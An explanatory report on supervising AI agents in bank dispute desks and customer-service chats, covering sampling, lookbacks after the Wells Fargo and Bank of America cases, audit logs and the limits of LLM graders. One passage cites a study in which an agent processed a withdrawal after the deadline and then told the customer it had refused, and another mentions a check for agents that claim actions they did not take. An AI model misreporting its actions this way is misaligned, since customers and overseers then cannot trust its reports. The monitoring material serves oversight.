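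For a tool that summarizes internal meetings, the proposal would save work at little risk. But it is hard to decide which tools count as low-risk. Wrongly refusing one $40 claim is a minor error, but an agent that misreads a rule can repeat it ten times a day for months. If the dispute department classifies its own agent as low-risk, it also decides that nobody else will test the agent. The second line should therefore at least approve the classification, even if the department does the testing.

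GFMA and JPMorgan Chase both asked the FSB not to describe agents as synthetic employees, and on this they got their way.

### Dividing the work on a dispute desk

Under the three lines of defense, the dispute department runs the agent and does the daily checks, compliance sets the standards and tests independently whether the department meets them, and internal audit examines the work of both. A bank could divide the checks like this:

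| Task | Who performs it | How often, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Approve or reject held cases | Dispute department | Every day |
| Review the random sample and correct errors | Dispute department | Every day |
| Set the triggers, the sampling fraction and the lowest acceptable catch rate | Compliance | When the agent or the rules change |
| Draw the cases for the random sample | Compliance, using software | Every day |
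| Retest decisions and plant known errors | Compliance | Every month |
| Examine both departments' records and repeat a draw | Internal audit | Every year |

Compliance should also set the number of errors at which the bank switches from sampling to approval. If the dispute department could change that number, it might raise it in a week when it has too few reviewers.

The three lines don't guarantee independence within a department. GFMA points out that business staff can now build their own AI tools without much programming. A dispute manager could therefore configure the agent, approve its cases and judge its performance. The Financial Stability Board recommends that banks assign monitoring after launch to people who did not design or develop the system, and record who is responsible at each stage. A team leader who helped write the agent's instructions could still run the dispute desk,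 but someone else should review the daily sample.

Compliance will rarely be able to test the language model itself. Most banks buy their models from a few companies, and GFMA notes that these companies don't share their training data or testing methods. Participants in the Bank of England's discussions also thought it was becoming untenable to validate complex models by tracing how inputs lead to outputs. Compliance can still test the agent's results, for example by giving it the same 100 old disputes with known answers before launch and after every update. The supplier therefore has to tell the bank when it changes the model, and the FSB advises banks to ask about oversight of updates before they buy.

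This work requires people who understand both the card rules and AI, and many banks seem to be short of them. The Bank of England's summary gives a lack of AI skills as one possible reason why second-line departments are cautious about AI and may delay its introduction. Participants disagreed about whether that much caution was justified.

### If compliance approves live cases

Suppose the bank asks compliance staff to approve the desk's 1,000 daily refusals because they know the card rules best. At first, this could catch more of the wrong refusals. At a catch rate of 80%, they would stop 24 of the 30 wrong refusals each day.

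Compliance has a conflict of interest when it tests the refusals, because it approved the six wrong ones that went out each day. A tester who reports them is reporting her colleagues' mistakes, and perhaps her own. She may still report them, but the bank shouldn't rely on that.

The problem is worse if compliance has misread the late-parcel rule in the same way as the agent. Its staff then approve all ten wrong refusals, and its testers later confirm the approvals because they make the same mistake. Internal audit or the customers would have to find the fault. If the auditors examine the desk once a year, the agent could wrongly refuse 3,650 claims between visits.

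Approving refusals would also leave compliance with less time to test. At four minutes each, 1,000 refusals a day would take 67 hours, the work of more than eight full-time employees. Reviewers in the dispute department might also become less careful if they expect compliance to catch their mistakes.

It is usually better for the dispute department to approve refusals and for compliance to test a sample of those approvals. But compliance also sets the standards, so it can still end up testing its own work. If a compliance officer misstates the card network's rule on late parcels in the manual, a colleague who compares refusals with the manual will miss the mistake. The tester should compare them with the network's rule instead.

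A compliance officer may still need to decide some live cases, such as a dispute that raises a legal question the manual doesn't cover. The bank can allow this for a small number of cases if it records who decided each one and has internal audit, or a separate compliance team, test the decisions later.

### If the dispute desk chooses its own sample

Suppose the manager of the dispute department chooses the 100 cases that her staff recheck each day. She picks only credits because a wrong credit comes out of her budget. The 4,000 daily credits contain 20 errors, so careful reviewers would measure an error rate of 0.5%, while the true rate for the whole desk is 1%. They would never find the misread late-parcel rule because the sample contains no refusals.

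The manager hasn't falsified anything, and every result in her report is correct. Compliance could test her reviewers' judgment on all 100 cases and find no fault. The error is in her choice of cases, and a person can discover it only by looking at the ones she left out.

A random draw doesn't help if the department can replace the cases it doesn't like. Suppose 100 of the day's 5,000 files are incomplete, and the agent decided 25 of them wrongly, which is half of the desk's errors. If reviewers swap every incomplete file for a complete one because it is easier to check, they will again measure an error rate of about 0.5% instead of the true 1%. Incomplete files should stay in the sample as undecidable cases.

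For these reasons, compliance should draw the sample of case numbers itself. It first needs a full list of cases. If customers submitted 5,000 claims and the agent's log contains only 4,940 decisions, compliance has to find the other 60 before it draws the sample, since those may be the cases where something went wrong. It should draw the sample after the agent has finished the cases and reviewers have given any required approvals, so that nobody can take extra care with the sampled cases.

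The dispute department can still examine additional cases that its clerks find suspicious, as long as the bank excludes those cases from its estimate of the error rate.

Compliance also has to find out what share of errors the department's reviewers catch. One way is to recheck cases that they marked as correct, but this takes a lot of work when errors are rare. In 20 days, the desk's 100 daily reviews would cover 2,000 cases, of which about 20 are wrong. If the reviewers caught 80% of the errors, they would find 16 and clear the other four along with 1,980 correct cases. If compliance then rechecked 300 of the cleared cases, it would have only a 48% chance of finding any of the four. Compliance can measure the catch rate sooner by planting errors, provided that it chooses them itself and doesn't tell the department which cases they are in.

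A small bank may have one compliance officer and no separate testing team. The FSB expects smaller institutions to adapt its practices to their size. An employee from the mortgage department could use a simple program to draw the random sample. The compliance officer could then spend her time reviewing a few late-parcel refusals and other decisions where one misunderstanding would affect many customers.

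### What internal audit looks for

Internal auditors can check the reviews without deciding thousands of disputes again. They can repeat one of compliance's random draws from the saved records and see whether the department reviewed exactly those cases. They can also trace an error from the day a reviewer found it to the day the bank corrected the agent. JPMorgan Chase recommends keeping records that show who authorized each important action and how far that authority went. Auditors could use these records to check that no one tested cases they had approved.

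Auditors can also use a known fault to test the other two lines. Suppose a customer's lawyer reveals the misread late-parcel rule after 30 days and 300 wrong refusals. If the department really sampled 2% of all cases at random and its reviewers recognized 80% of errors, they would have had less than a 1% chance of missing the fault for that long. The auditors should suspect that the sample left out refusals or that the reviewers also misread the rule.

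## Why do some systematic errors surface only in a lookback review?

A repeated error can pass both approval and sampling if reviewers have no reason to call the cases wrong. The bank may learn of it only years later, and must then search its files for the customers the error harmed.

From April 2012 to November 2020, for example, Wells Fargo customers could avoid a monthly account fee, usually $10 or $12, by making ten or more debit card purchases "and/or payments" from the account in a statement month. According to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022), the bank counted only debit card transactions, and only those that posted during the month. The bank could still charge the fee to a customer who met the advertised condition with six card purchases and four bill payments.

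A reviewer who counted purchases the way the bank did would have found six and approved the fee. She could have checked every account and missed the error, because she would have repeated it each time. Someone had to compare the count with the brochure to notice it. The bank wrongly charged more than 4 million account holders, and the compensation came to more than $141 million.

Reviewers can also follow a bad practice that nobody has asked them to question. From at least 2011 to October 2016, Wells Fargo's fraud software flagged suspect accounts for employees to review. If the bank believed a deposit was fraudulent, it typically froze all the customer's accounts instead of holding only that deposit. More than a million customers lost access to their money for an average of at least two weeks. The employees were apparently asked to judge only whether a deposit was suspicious, and not whether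 the bank should freeze everything else.

Other faults affect too few customers for a sample to find them quickly. Between July 2013 and September 2018, Wells Fargo wrongly recorded about 190 mortgage borrowers as dead, or about three a month, so it never considered offering them easier loan terms. With the 2% sample described earlier, reviewers would have needed about 20 months on average to catch one. They might never have caught one, because the bank offered these terms without an application. It made no decision about the 190 borrowers, so a sample of its decisions would have left them out.

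A sample can also leave out refusals entirely, as when the manager of the invented dispute desk had her staff recheck only credits.

### Eight years of wrong refusals at Wells Fargo

A mortgage modification changes the terms of a loan so that a borrower who has fallen behind can afford the payments and keep her home. Wells Fargo used software to decide who qualified. The calculation included attorneys' fees for the foreclosure, and the software overstated them. This made some qualified borrowers, presumably those close to the limit, appear unqualified.

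Complaints helped the CFPB detect some of the violations at Wells Fargo, but borrowers were unlikely to spot this one. They never paid the overstated fees, according to a company filing quoted in Get Out of Debt Guy's *625 People Denied Mortgage Loan Modifications and 400 Foreclosed On Because*. Borrowers saw only that the bank had refused them a loan modification or hadn't offered one.

The bank itself noticed the problem in late 2013. The CFPB found that the bank reviewed the problem, concluded that it hadn't affected anyone's chances of a modification, and tried to correct the calculation. In March 2018, the bank determined that the correction hadn't worked and that it was still failing to offer modifications to some borrowers.

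The bank's count of victims then kept rising. In August 2018, it disclosed about 625 wrong decisions, 400 of which ended in foreclosure, according to Fortune's *Wells Fargo May Have Accidentally Foreclosed 400 Homes* (2018). By November, the figures were 870 and 545 (Fortune, 2018). The first count covered a single error in accounts in foreclosure between April 2010 and October 2015. A wider review then found related errors in the maximum fees, which extended the period to April 2018, according to the filing quoted in Gibbs Law Group's *Wells Fargo Revises Estimate*. The law firm Keller Rohrback later put the number at more than 1,800 customers.

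By December 2022, the CFPB had counted about 3,200 mortgage accounts. Its count included every incorrect outcome for borrowers in difficulty, so it may cover more kinds of harm than the earlier counts. The bank had originally set aside $8 million but was now paying these borrowers about $77.2 million, an average of $24,000 per account.

Borrowers also sued. In its *Order re Motion for Class Certification* (2020), the US District Court for the Northern District of California let those who had lost their homes proceed as a group. The settlements reached $40.3 million, according to Shaak's *Class Action Lawsuit Argues Wells Fargo Needs to Do More for Consumers*. The OCC (2021) fined the bank $250 million over its program for borrowers in difficulty and its failure to comply with an earlier order. In its *Consent Order* (2021), the OCC blamed weak controls and oversight for the bank's failure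 to detect and count wrong decisions in time. It also found that internal auditors hadn't covered every aspect of the problems the bank already knew about.

### Bank of America's fraud filter

During the pandemic, Bank of America paid unemployment benefits for 12 states onto prepaid debit cards. Criminals stole from some of these cards, and others falsely claimed theft. Until late September 2020, an employee investigating a report of an unauthorized payment might compare the payment's location with the cardholder's home, look at cash machine footage or call the cardholder.

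Claims surged that summer. On September 28, the bank began running them through an automated filter with three indicators of fraud. If a claim matched any indicator, the bank rejected it without further investigation and froze the cardholder's account, according to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022) on Bank of America. Some people went months without their benefits, and some faced eviction or lost their cars. In March 2021, the bank replaced the freezes with blocks that cardholders could lift by proving their identity, but it kept rejecting claims based on the filter's results alone until June 8, 2021. By then it had used the filter to reject about 188,000 claims from people it later had to compensate.

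The bank also applied the filter to more than 11,000 Californian claims it had already investigated and paid, and reversed the credits. Until at least December 2021, it corrected these reversals only for customers who asked.

Unlike the fault in Wells Fargo's software, the danger here was known. The CFPB concluded that the bank knew, or should have known, before launch that the filter would reject valid claims. Employees had acknowledged in an internal presentation that proper fraud decisions required a detailed review of each account, which they considered "unmanageable" at that volume.

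The bank did notice one fault in the system fairly quickly. For about two months that fall, flagged accounts stayed open when the bank's plan required freezing them. The bank froze most of them in December. It was evidently checking whether the software followed the plan, but those checks couldn't show whether the plan was wrong.

The CFPB doesn't explain how the wrong rejections were first discovered. Executives did hear of some cases. Until March 2021, a Californian who complained of hardship could avoid having the state verify her identity again only if her complaint reached executives through a politician, a lawyer, a legal aid group or the media. According to the CFPB, two regulators fined the bank a total of $225 million in July 2022 and ordered it to compensate customers. Like Wells Fargo, the bank settled without admitting or denying the findings.

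### The Independent Foreclosure Review

Wells Fargo could search its files for a known fault, but US regulators set a much harder task after the robo-signing scandal. In 2011 and 2012, they required 16 mortgage companies to hire consultants to find borrowers harmed by any error in the handling of foreclosures in 2009 and 2010. GAO, which audits federal programs for Congress, describes what happened in *Foreclosure Review* (2014).

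The consultants had to apply federal law, the laws of different states and the rules of several modification programs. Some reported having 16,000 test questions, according to Mondaq, and a full review of one file took up to 50 hours, according to DS News. At 50 hours each, reviewing the files of all 4.4 million eligible borrowers would have taken more than 100,000 people a year. Most files presumably took less time, and the regulators used sampling to reduce the work. However, GAO's *Foreclosure Review* (2013) found that their sampling approach did not let them monitor progress toward finding as many harmed borrowers as possible.

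In January 2013, the regulators replaced most of the unfinished reviews with a $9.3 billion settlement, according to American Banker's *Five Takeaways from GAO's Tough Criticism of Independent Foreclosure Reviews*. By August, they had ended the reviews for all but one of the 16 companies. The other 15 had to pay $3.9 billion in cash, or about $890 per borrower, and provide $6 billion in help to prevent foreclosures. The projected cost of finishing the reviews was one factor in the negotiations.

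Most eligible borrowers had received between $300 and $125,000 by the end of 2013. A borrower could get a check even if nobody had found an error in her file, and a borrower who had suffered a serious error might get less than a completed review would have awarded her.

It is hard to tell whether borrowers as a whole lost out. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by Better Markets, reported from a draft of GAO's study that a full review could have paid them $1.5 billion more. In the published study, GAO concluded that the cash total was generally within a reasonable range. The answer depends on how many files contained harmful errors, and the consultants stopped before establishing that.

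### Which check would have found the faults sooner?

The judgments in this table are inferences from the orders and reports, since nobody tested these alternatives at the time. In an independent recalculation, someone works out the decision again from the original data, without using the figures or rules under test.

| Case | Approval of every case | A larger random sample | A sample of refusals | Independent recalculation |
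|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wells Fargo's modifications | Probably not | Probably not | Only if reviewers worked out the fees themselves | Yes |
| Bank of America's filter | Yes, if staff investigated each claim | Yes, but a small one would do | Yes, within days | Only if it used evidence beyond the three indicators |
| Foreclosures in 2009 and 2010 | Only if signers had time to read | Yes, if reviewers compared files with bank records | Yes, for wrongly refused modifications | Yes, for wrong amounts |

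A small sample probably doesn't explain why the errors at Wells Fargo went undetected for eight years. If the bank had sampled a random 2% of all its modification decisions, and reviewers had recognized 80% of the errors they saw, the chance of missing all 870 wrong decisions would have been less than one in a million. Either the sample left out refusals, or reviewers accepted the fee the software gave them. Having an employee approve each refusal would not have helped if the approval screen showed the same fee.

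The bank already knew in late 2013 that the fees were wrong. If it had recalculated past decisions with the correct fees then, it would probably have found the wrongly refused borrowers more than four years sooner than it did. By repeating the recalculation on new cases, it could also have seen that its correction had failed.

Rerunning Bank of America's filter would have produced the same rejections, so the bank needed people to investigate some of the rejected claims from scratch. If only 5% of the rejections were wrong and investigators recognized 80% of the errors, a random sample of 100 rejections would have had a 98% chance of revealing at least one error. The bank was rejecting more than 700 claims a day that it later had to compensate, so it could have drawn such a sample on the first day. But since its employees already expected errors, the sample would have been more useful for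 estimating how common errors were.

In the foreclosure cases, a person had formally approved each affidavit, so another signature would have added little. Regularly comparing a few hundred files with the underlying records would probably have revealed the main weaknesses before millions of foreclosures needed review. Recalculating the amounts owed would have been cheaper, but it wouldn't have shown that an employee had sworn to facts she hadn't checked.

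### How to carry out a lookback

Suppose the bank in the hypothetical dispute-desk example discovers after 90 days that its agent misread the late-parcel rule. By then, the agent has refused 1,350 missing-parcel claims as late, including 900 that customers had made in time.

The bank first has to find out when the fault began and ended. It may have begun when the agent launched, when the supplier changed the language model or when someone edited the instructions, so staff should test cases from before and after each change. They should also check the clerks' decisions from before the launch, because the clerks used the same badly worded manual. The bank can treat the fault as over once tests show that the agent decides new cases correctly. Wells Fargo dated its first correction to October 2015, but related errors continued until 2018. The OCC later required Wells Fargo to test its tools after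 every change.

Next, the bank identifies everyone the fault could have affected. It should start with a wide group, because the first count at Wells Fargo was too narrow. The group includes the customers behind the 1,350 refusals, but the agent may also have told others in a chat that they were too late to file a claim, so they never did. Former customers belong in the group too. Bank of America's compensation plan had to explain how the bank would find people who no longer had an active card.

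The bank then reruns the decisions. Software can recount the days from the promised delivery date and separate the 900 wrong refusals from the 450 correct ones. The recount shows only that the 900 customers claimed in time. The agent stopped once it decided the claims were late, so someone still has to find out whether the parcels arrived. At four minutes a case, that takes 60 hours. If the average claim is $80, the bank could instead pay all 900 customers a total of $72,000 and spare them the wait. The foreclosure regulators made a similar choice, but with far larger sums and harm that varied much more from case to case.

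While this work continues, the bank has to keep the harm from growing. The OCC told Wells Fargo to determine whether it needed to pause foreclosures for affected borrowers until it had compensated them. On the dispute desk, the bank could stop charging interest on the disputed amounts.

Repaying the refused amount may not be enough. The CFPB required Bank of America to pay for the disputed transactions and add a lump sum for the financial harm customers suffered while they couldn't use their accounts. Customers with larger losses could submit evidence to an independent payment administrator. On the dispute desk, a customer who missed her rent because of a wrong refusal might show the bank proof of the late fee.

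The compensation formula can itself contain a systematic error, so someone outside the team should check it. In a separate Wells Fargo settlement, an independent reviewer found that the bank's formula for certain credits and refunds underpaid people, according to the Department of Justice. The reviewer made the bank pay another $658,344.

Finally, the bank sends the money and reports what it has done. It shouldn't wait for customers to ask, since many won't know that the refusal was wrong. If a payment came back or a check went uncashed, Bank of America had to make reasonable attempts for 360 days to find the customer's address. It couldn't require customers to give up any legal rights in return for the money. Its report to the CFPB had to identify every affected customer it evaluated and the amount it had paid each one. A bank should also report how many customers it couldn't find and how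 it decided the doubtful cases, so that auditors can tell whether the lookback is complete.

### What the agent must have logged

None of these three cases involved an AI agent. In *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems*, Galletti (2026) warns that an agent's unexpected actions can be hard to spot in real time and that the problems can compound as the agent keeps working in a bank's systems. Galletti is describing a risk, not a documented case.

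Lookbacks may be harder with an agent than with conventional software, which normally gives the same answer when a bank reruns it on the same data. A language model may give a different answer, and the supplier may have withdrawn the version the bank used. The bank therefore needs a record of what the agent did at the time.

| What the log should contain | How it helps in the late-parcel lookback |
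|---|---|
| Model version, with the date of each change | Shows whether the fault began with an update |
| Exact instructions, including the manual's wording that day | Shows which cases the badly worded rule could have affected |
| Data the agent saw, including the purchase, promised delivery and claim dates | Lets the bank count the days again |
| Decision and the rule behind it | Separates late-parcel refusals from other refusals |
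| Actions, letters and chat messages | Shows what each customer received and was told |
| Reviewer's decision and what was on her screen | Helps explain why approval missed the fault |

The log has to contain a copy of the data the agent received, because a link to a customer record shows only what the record contains now. If a shop has corrected the promised delivery date since the refusal, a reviewer who follows the link may blame the agent for ignoring a date that was not in the record at the time.

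Missing log fields make the review much slower. If the log contains the reason for each refusal and all the dates, software can find and recount the 1,350 late-parcel cases almost immediately. If it contains the reason but not the dates, people have to open those cases, which takes 90 hours at four minutes each. If it contains only the word "refused", they have to open all 90,000 refusals from the 90 days, which takes 6,000 hours.

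The bank also has to keep its logs long enough to identify the customers a fault harmed. The fault at Wells Fargo ran for eight years. If a fault of that length harmed customers at a steady rate, a bank that deleted its logs after two years could use them to identify only about a quarter of those customers.

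## How are AI customer-service conversations checked after they happen?

Banks save each conversation, score some or all of them against a list of questions, then correct the agent and contact customers it misled. They can rarely approve each reply beforehand because the customer is waiting. If a reviewer spent one minute on each reply, a chat with ten replies would take ten minutes longer. A fund manager who emails BNY can wait while a manager there checks the draft reply, but a customer in a chat window would probably give up.

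The bank can still hold an action that results from the conversation, such as a credit, for approval. The main live safeguard for the replies themselves is handover to staff. One firm in the FCA's *Outcomes monitoring* (2026), a review of how financial firms check that customers get good results, uses a chatbot that looks for keywords suggesting a customer may be vulnerable. It passes these cases to the right team as a priority. But if the agent gives wrong advice and the customer believes it, neither has a reason to involve staff, so only someone who reads the conversation later can find the mistake.

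### What regulators expect

Britain's Consumer Duty requires financial firms to monitor how retail customers fare, find the causes of any harm and act on them. The FCA has criticized firms that used activity figures, such as the number of completed reviews, in place of evidence about customers. A bank that scores every conversation must therefore still show what it found, what it changed and whether customers did better afterward. Britain plans no separate rules for AI, and PwC's *Scaling customer-facing AI* quotes the FCA's chief data officer as saying that frameworks like the Duty provide "enough regulatory bite".

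In the United States, a bank's brokerage affiliate may have to follow the rules of FINRA, which oversees brokerage firms. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) has a new section on generative AI and is the first of these annual reports to discuss the risks of AI agents, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). FINRA holds that its rules, including Rule 3110 on supervision, apply whatever technology a firm uses. A chatbot's messages may count as correspondence, retail communications or institutional communications, each with its own review and retention requirements, according to Plyler's *FINRA Highlights Trends and Risks in Member Firms’ Use of GenAI* (2025).

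FINRA's expectations also cover software that checks the conversations. FindKnowDo's *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026* reports that if a firm relies on generative AI for supervision, its procedures must consider the model's integrity, reliability and accuracy. A brokerage that uses one model to grade another therefore needs evidence of how well the grading model works.

Before its leadership changed in 2025, the CFPB said that banks' chatbots must comply with existing consumer law. It had received complaints about chatbots and found violations where institutions failed to resolve customers' problems with accessing their money or making payments. In May 2025 it withdrew 67 guidance documents, according to NCLC (2025), a consumer law group. Before relying on a CFPB statement, a bank should check that it still stands, for example in Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded &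 Remaining*. The withdrawal didn't repeal the underlying statutes, so a customer who reports an unauthorized transfer in a chat still has her legal rights.

Complaints need particular attention because a customer may make one in the middle of a conversation about something else. If the AI agent apologizes and moves on, the complaint may go unrecorded. Reviewers should check for these missed complaints, especially if the bank uses the number of complaints to decide what else to investigate.

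### From choosing a conversation to correcting the agent

*CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a detailed version of this process at Keeta, a food-delivery service owned by Meituan. A language model separate from the agent gives each conversation a suspicion score. The system then picks conversations for closer analysis from those with the highest scores, those with scores near the threshold and, to catch new kinds of failure, those with low scores or rare kinds of cases.

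An analyst model works out what the customer wanted, what the agent did and which rule applied. A separate reviewer model then challenges the analysis. Neither model sees earlier quality scores or the agent's version, since these could influence its judgment. If the reviewer lacks the evidence to confirm a failure, the system marks the case as inconclusive instead of passing it.

A bank could score conversations on four subjects:

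| Subject | Question for the reviewer | Evidence beyond the transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Was the advice right, and did the agent do what it said it did? | The original rule and a log of the agent's actions |
| Fairness | Would another customer have received the same answer? | Similar conversations with different customers |
| Disclosure | Did the agent mention the fees, deadlines and conditions that applied? | The product terms and required wording |
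| Vulnerability | Did the agent notice signs of difficulty and respond properly? | The customer's record and what happened after any handover |

The log of actions matters because a transcript can look correct when the agent has done something else. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested agents on banking conduct rules. In a typical failure, the agent processed a credit withdrawal after the deadline, then told the customer that the deadline had passed. A reviewer who saw only the transcript would have approved what looked like a correct refusal. The customer's question came from a script that assumed a refusal, which may have encouraged the agent's false answer.

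A scoring guide in *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) has a separate yes-or-no question for whether the agent claimed to have done something it didn't do. The guide also has a category for conversations that the agent correctly transferred to a person, so graders don't have to count them as failures.

Reviewers then need to agree on what counts as an error. In *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026), two people independently checked 80 conversations with an agent that takes food and drink orders. They agreed on whether there was a defect in 72 of the conversations, or 90%. But defects were rare, so they would have agreed on 74% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was (0.90 − 0.74)/(1 − 0.74), or about 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement. One reviewer flagged 15 conversations and the other flagged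 nine. In seven of their eight disagreements, one of them had missed a real defect.

A bank can calibrate its reviewers by giving them the same conversations, comparing their scores and rewriting any question they interpret differently. It should repeat this regularly. In *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (Sayyad, Emmons and colleagues, 2026), three people rated voice conversations after a calibration meeting, and their average scores for speech clarity still differed by up to 1.1 points on a five-point scale.

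When reviewers confirm an error, the bank has to help the customer and fix the agent. One firm that the FCA praises reopens the case, corrects the outcome, updates the customer and coaches the employee. With an AI agent, the bank first has to work out what needs correcting. Jiang and colleagues separate mistakes by the agent's model from badly written policies, faulty tools and wrong verdicts by the grader, and train the model only on its own mistakes. If a bank's manual misstates its rule on late parcels, the bank should rewrite the manual before it considers retraining the agent.

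After five rounds of training at Keeta, the share of test conversations with a confirmed failure fell from 6.42% to 1.97%. The same inspection method helped choose the training cases and measure the result, so any kind of failure it overlooks could remain. But customer satisfaction also rose, from 4.6 percentage points below the previous agent's to about the same level.

After the bank corrects a problem, it should check later conversations to see whether the correction worked. The FCA describes a firm that found problems in its live chat and responded with training, clearer ownership of cases and better escalation. Later evidence showed that staff were still passing customers from one person to another.

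### Small samples or every conversation?

Call centers typically review less than 5% of calls by hand, according to *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026). Reviewing every call by hand would take too long. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026), human reviewers needed 24 to 36 minutes per conversation. At that rate, reviewing 10,000 conversations a day would take at least 4,000 hours of work each day. Their review was unusually detailed, but even five-minute checks would take more than 800 hours.

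A language model can score all 10,000 conversations. Sayyad and colleagues estimate that human ratings cost roughly 100 times as much as machine ratings of the same conversations. Machine scoring also lets a bank search for rare problems that a small sample would almost certainly miss. But if the model misinterprets a grading question, it will repeat the error in every conversation it scores.

Irrelevant details can also change a grader's verdict. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues gave 18 models 3,000 real call-center transcripts, then changed details such as the employee's name, the level of politeness or the customer's status. Depending on the model, this reversed 5.4% to 13% of the yes-or-no verdicts. Information about the employee's past performance had the largest effect, reversing up to 16.4%. Telling the models to be fair helped only modestly. A bank can avoid part of the problem by hiding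 such information from the grader, as Keeta does.

### How well do language models grade conversations?

Models do well when the transcript contains everything they need. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025) compared a model with human annotators on 522 summaries of support cases. Both checked whether each summary included the customer's problem and the agent's commitments, and whether it was true to the conversation. The model matched an expert's answers better than the annotators did on almost every measure and worked about 15 times faster.

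Models can also sort conversations by subject. In *Operationalising Multi-Dimensional Evaluation for Conversational Agents* (2026), an automated grader classified customers' requests. Compared with 12,980 human labels, its classifications scored 0.93 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision and recall. Only one person labeled each record, so it is unknown how often two people would have agreed.

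Finding broken rules is harder. In *CompliBench*, Yang, Yao and colleagues (2026) created 318 artificial customer-service conversations in healthcare, insurance and airlines. They altered some of the agent's instructions so that it broke the original rules, then asked models to find the violations. The table gives the range of results across the three industries.

| Grader | Violations it recognized | Conversations it judged correctly at every turn |
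|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51–57% | 11–18% |
| GPT-5 | 78–84% | 28–47% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91–95% | 49–57% |
| Small model trained for this task | 87–89% | 39–51% |

The researchers deliberately made the violations difficult by favoring ones that another model had missed. Newer models would probably do better. The small model's results are encouraging for banks because it detected more violations than GPT-5 after training on 1,400 examples, all from the airline industry.

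When GPT-5 missed a violation, it had usually matched the agent's reply to the wrong rule. It also accepted replies that were similar to the required action but didn't satisfy the rule. For example, it approved a reply that continued the conversation when the agent should have transferred the customer to a person. GPT-5 was often too strict with correct replies, for instance rejecting paraphrases that the rule allowed.

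Handovers also caused problems in Singh and colleagues' study. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 graded 242 retail and telecom conversations that three people also scored. The models and people gave similar scores for how efficiently the agent used its turns but very different scores for safety, especially in telecom, where people gave the agent 0.99 for its handling of irreversible actions and both models gave it about 0.2. Singh and colleagues attribute the gap partly to inconsistent judgments about handovers. The models sometimes credited the agent for passing a risky request to a person and sometimes penalized it for leaving the task unfinished. A bank that relies on handover as its live safeguard should have people check how its grader scores handovers.

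Some automated graders record errors that the bank's system then doesn't act on. Zhang and colleagues found that the automated check on the ordering agent had caught two of the nine recurring problems that people identified in one group of conversations, and none of the 23 defects in another. Yet the grader had written notes about possible bugs in 125 of 220 conversations, and 114 of the notes described problems with the cart or order confirmation. Its scoring form had only three categories, so it filed 113 of those 114 under "brand voice". The system that decided whether a conversation had failed didn't use these scores.

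A bank could make the same mistake if its grader scores politeness, relevance and resolution but has no category for wrong advice. The bank also has to act on low scores, for example by sending the conversation to a reviewer. Like the auditor model described earlier, the grader needs to see the whole case. The errors that the ordering agent's check missed most often were visible only across several turns, such as when a customer mentioned an allergy and then confirmed an order that contained the ingredient. A bank customer might mention early on that her husband has died, and the agent might later ask her to have him call.

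An AI grader's high agreement with human reviewers can be misleading. In Sayyad and colleagues' study, a model came within one point of the average human score for accent handling in 92% of conversations. But people gave an average of 4.88 out of 5, so a program that always gave a 5 would also have agreed with them most of the time. *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (2026) recommends calibrating graders for high-risk financial uses against examples that people have rated, with periodic checks by experts. Those examples should include enough known errors to show what the grader misses. The bank should retest the grader whenever the grader's model changes, because one newer model in Sayyad's study gave noticeably lower scores on several subjects.

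### A British bank's simulated customers

Researchers at NatWest have published one of the few detailed accounts from banking. *Large-Scale ChatBot Validation Through Customer Digital Twin Simulations* (Iglesias, Batra and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of a customer-facing chatbot at a large, unnamed British bank. The researchers used past conversations and transaction data to build simulated customers, had them talk to the chatbot, and scored the results with a language model. Staff experts also tested the chatbot, and others tried to manipulate it.

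The simulations were a practical way to test fairness because the researchers could repeat a case with a different kind of customer. They varied the customer's gender, age, nationality and command of English, and found that accuracy was consistent across the groups. They also simulated angry, anxious and confused customers. Only the confused customers made the chatbot noticeably more likely to reach no conclusion, because they gave too little information.

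The paper reports that the model's scores agreed strongly with the experts' on objective questions, but it gives no figure. The simulated customers were calmer than real ones unless the researchers told them to be angry. Much of this work took place before real customers used the chatbot, and the paper doesn't report how often reviewers found errors in live conversations. But the bank can use the same method after launch by replaying past conversations whenever it changes the model.

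### Wrong advice in one conversation in 2,000

Suppose a bank's agent holds 10,000 conversations a day, of which about 100 concern missing parcels. In five of those 100, it misreads the late-parcel rule and wrongly tells the customer that it is too late to dispute the charge. These customers never file a claim, so the dispute desk has no refusals to review.

The bank's staff can review 100 conversations a day, and they recognize 80% of the wrong advice they see. How soon they find the fault depends on which conversations they open:

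| Conversations reviewed each day | Customers wrongly advised up to the first catch, on average | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 at random | 125 | 25 days |
| 50 about missing parcels, 50 at random | 2 or 3 | Less than a day |
| 50 on one of 20 risky topics in rotation, 50 at random | About 50 | 10 days |
| 100 of those that a machine grader flags | 8 | Less than 2 days |

With a random sample, reviewers have a 30% chance of still not having found the fault after 30 days. If they spend half of their reviews on the right topic, they find it almost immediately, but the bank has to suspect that topic first. A recent rule change, repeated customer questions or an error on the dispute desk could prompt that suspicion. Without such a clue, the bank can rotate through the topics on which bad advice could cost customers money. The random half of the reviews can still catch faults on topics that nobody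 thought to list, though it takes an average of 50 days to find one that occurs five times a day.

The last row is for a hypothetical grader that flags 80% of the wrong advice and 5% of the other conversations. It would flag about 504 conversations a day, only four of which contain the wrong advice. Reviewers who open 100 of the flagged conversations at random would still find the wrong advice quickly, unless they or the grader rely on the same misleading manual as the agent.

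The number of flags is a poor guide to the number of errors. Zhang and colleagues discuss a standard correction:

true error rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

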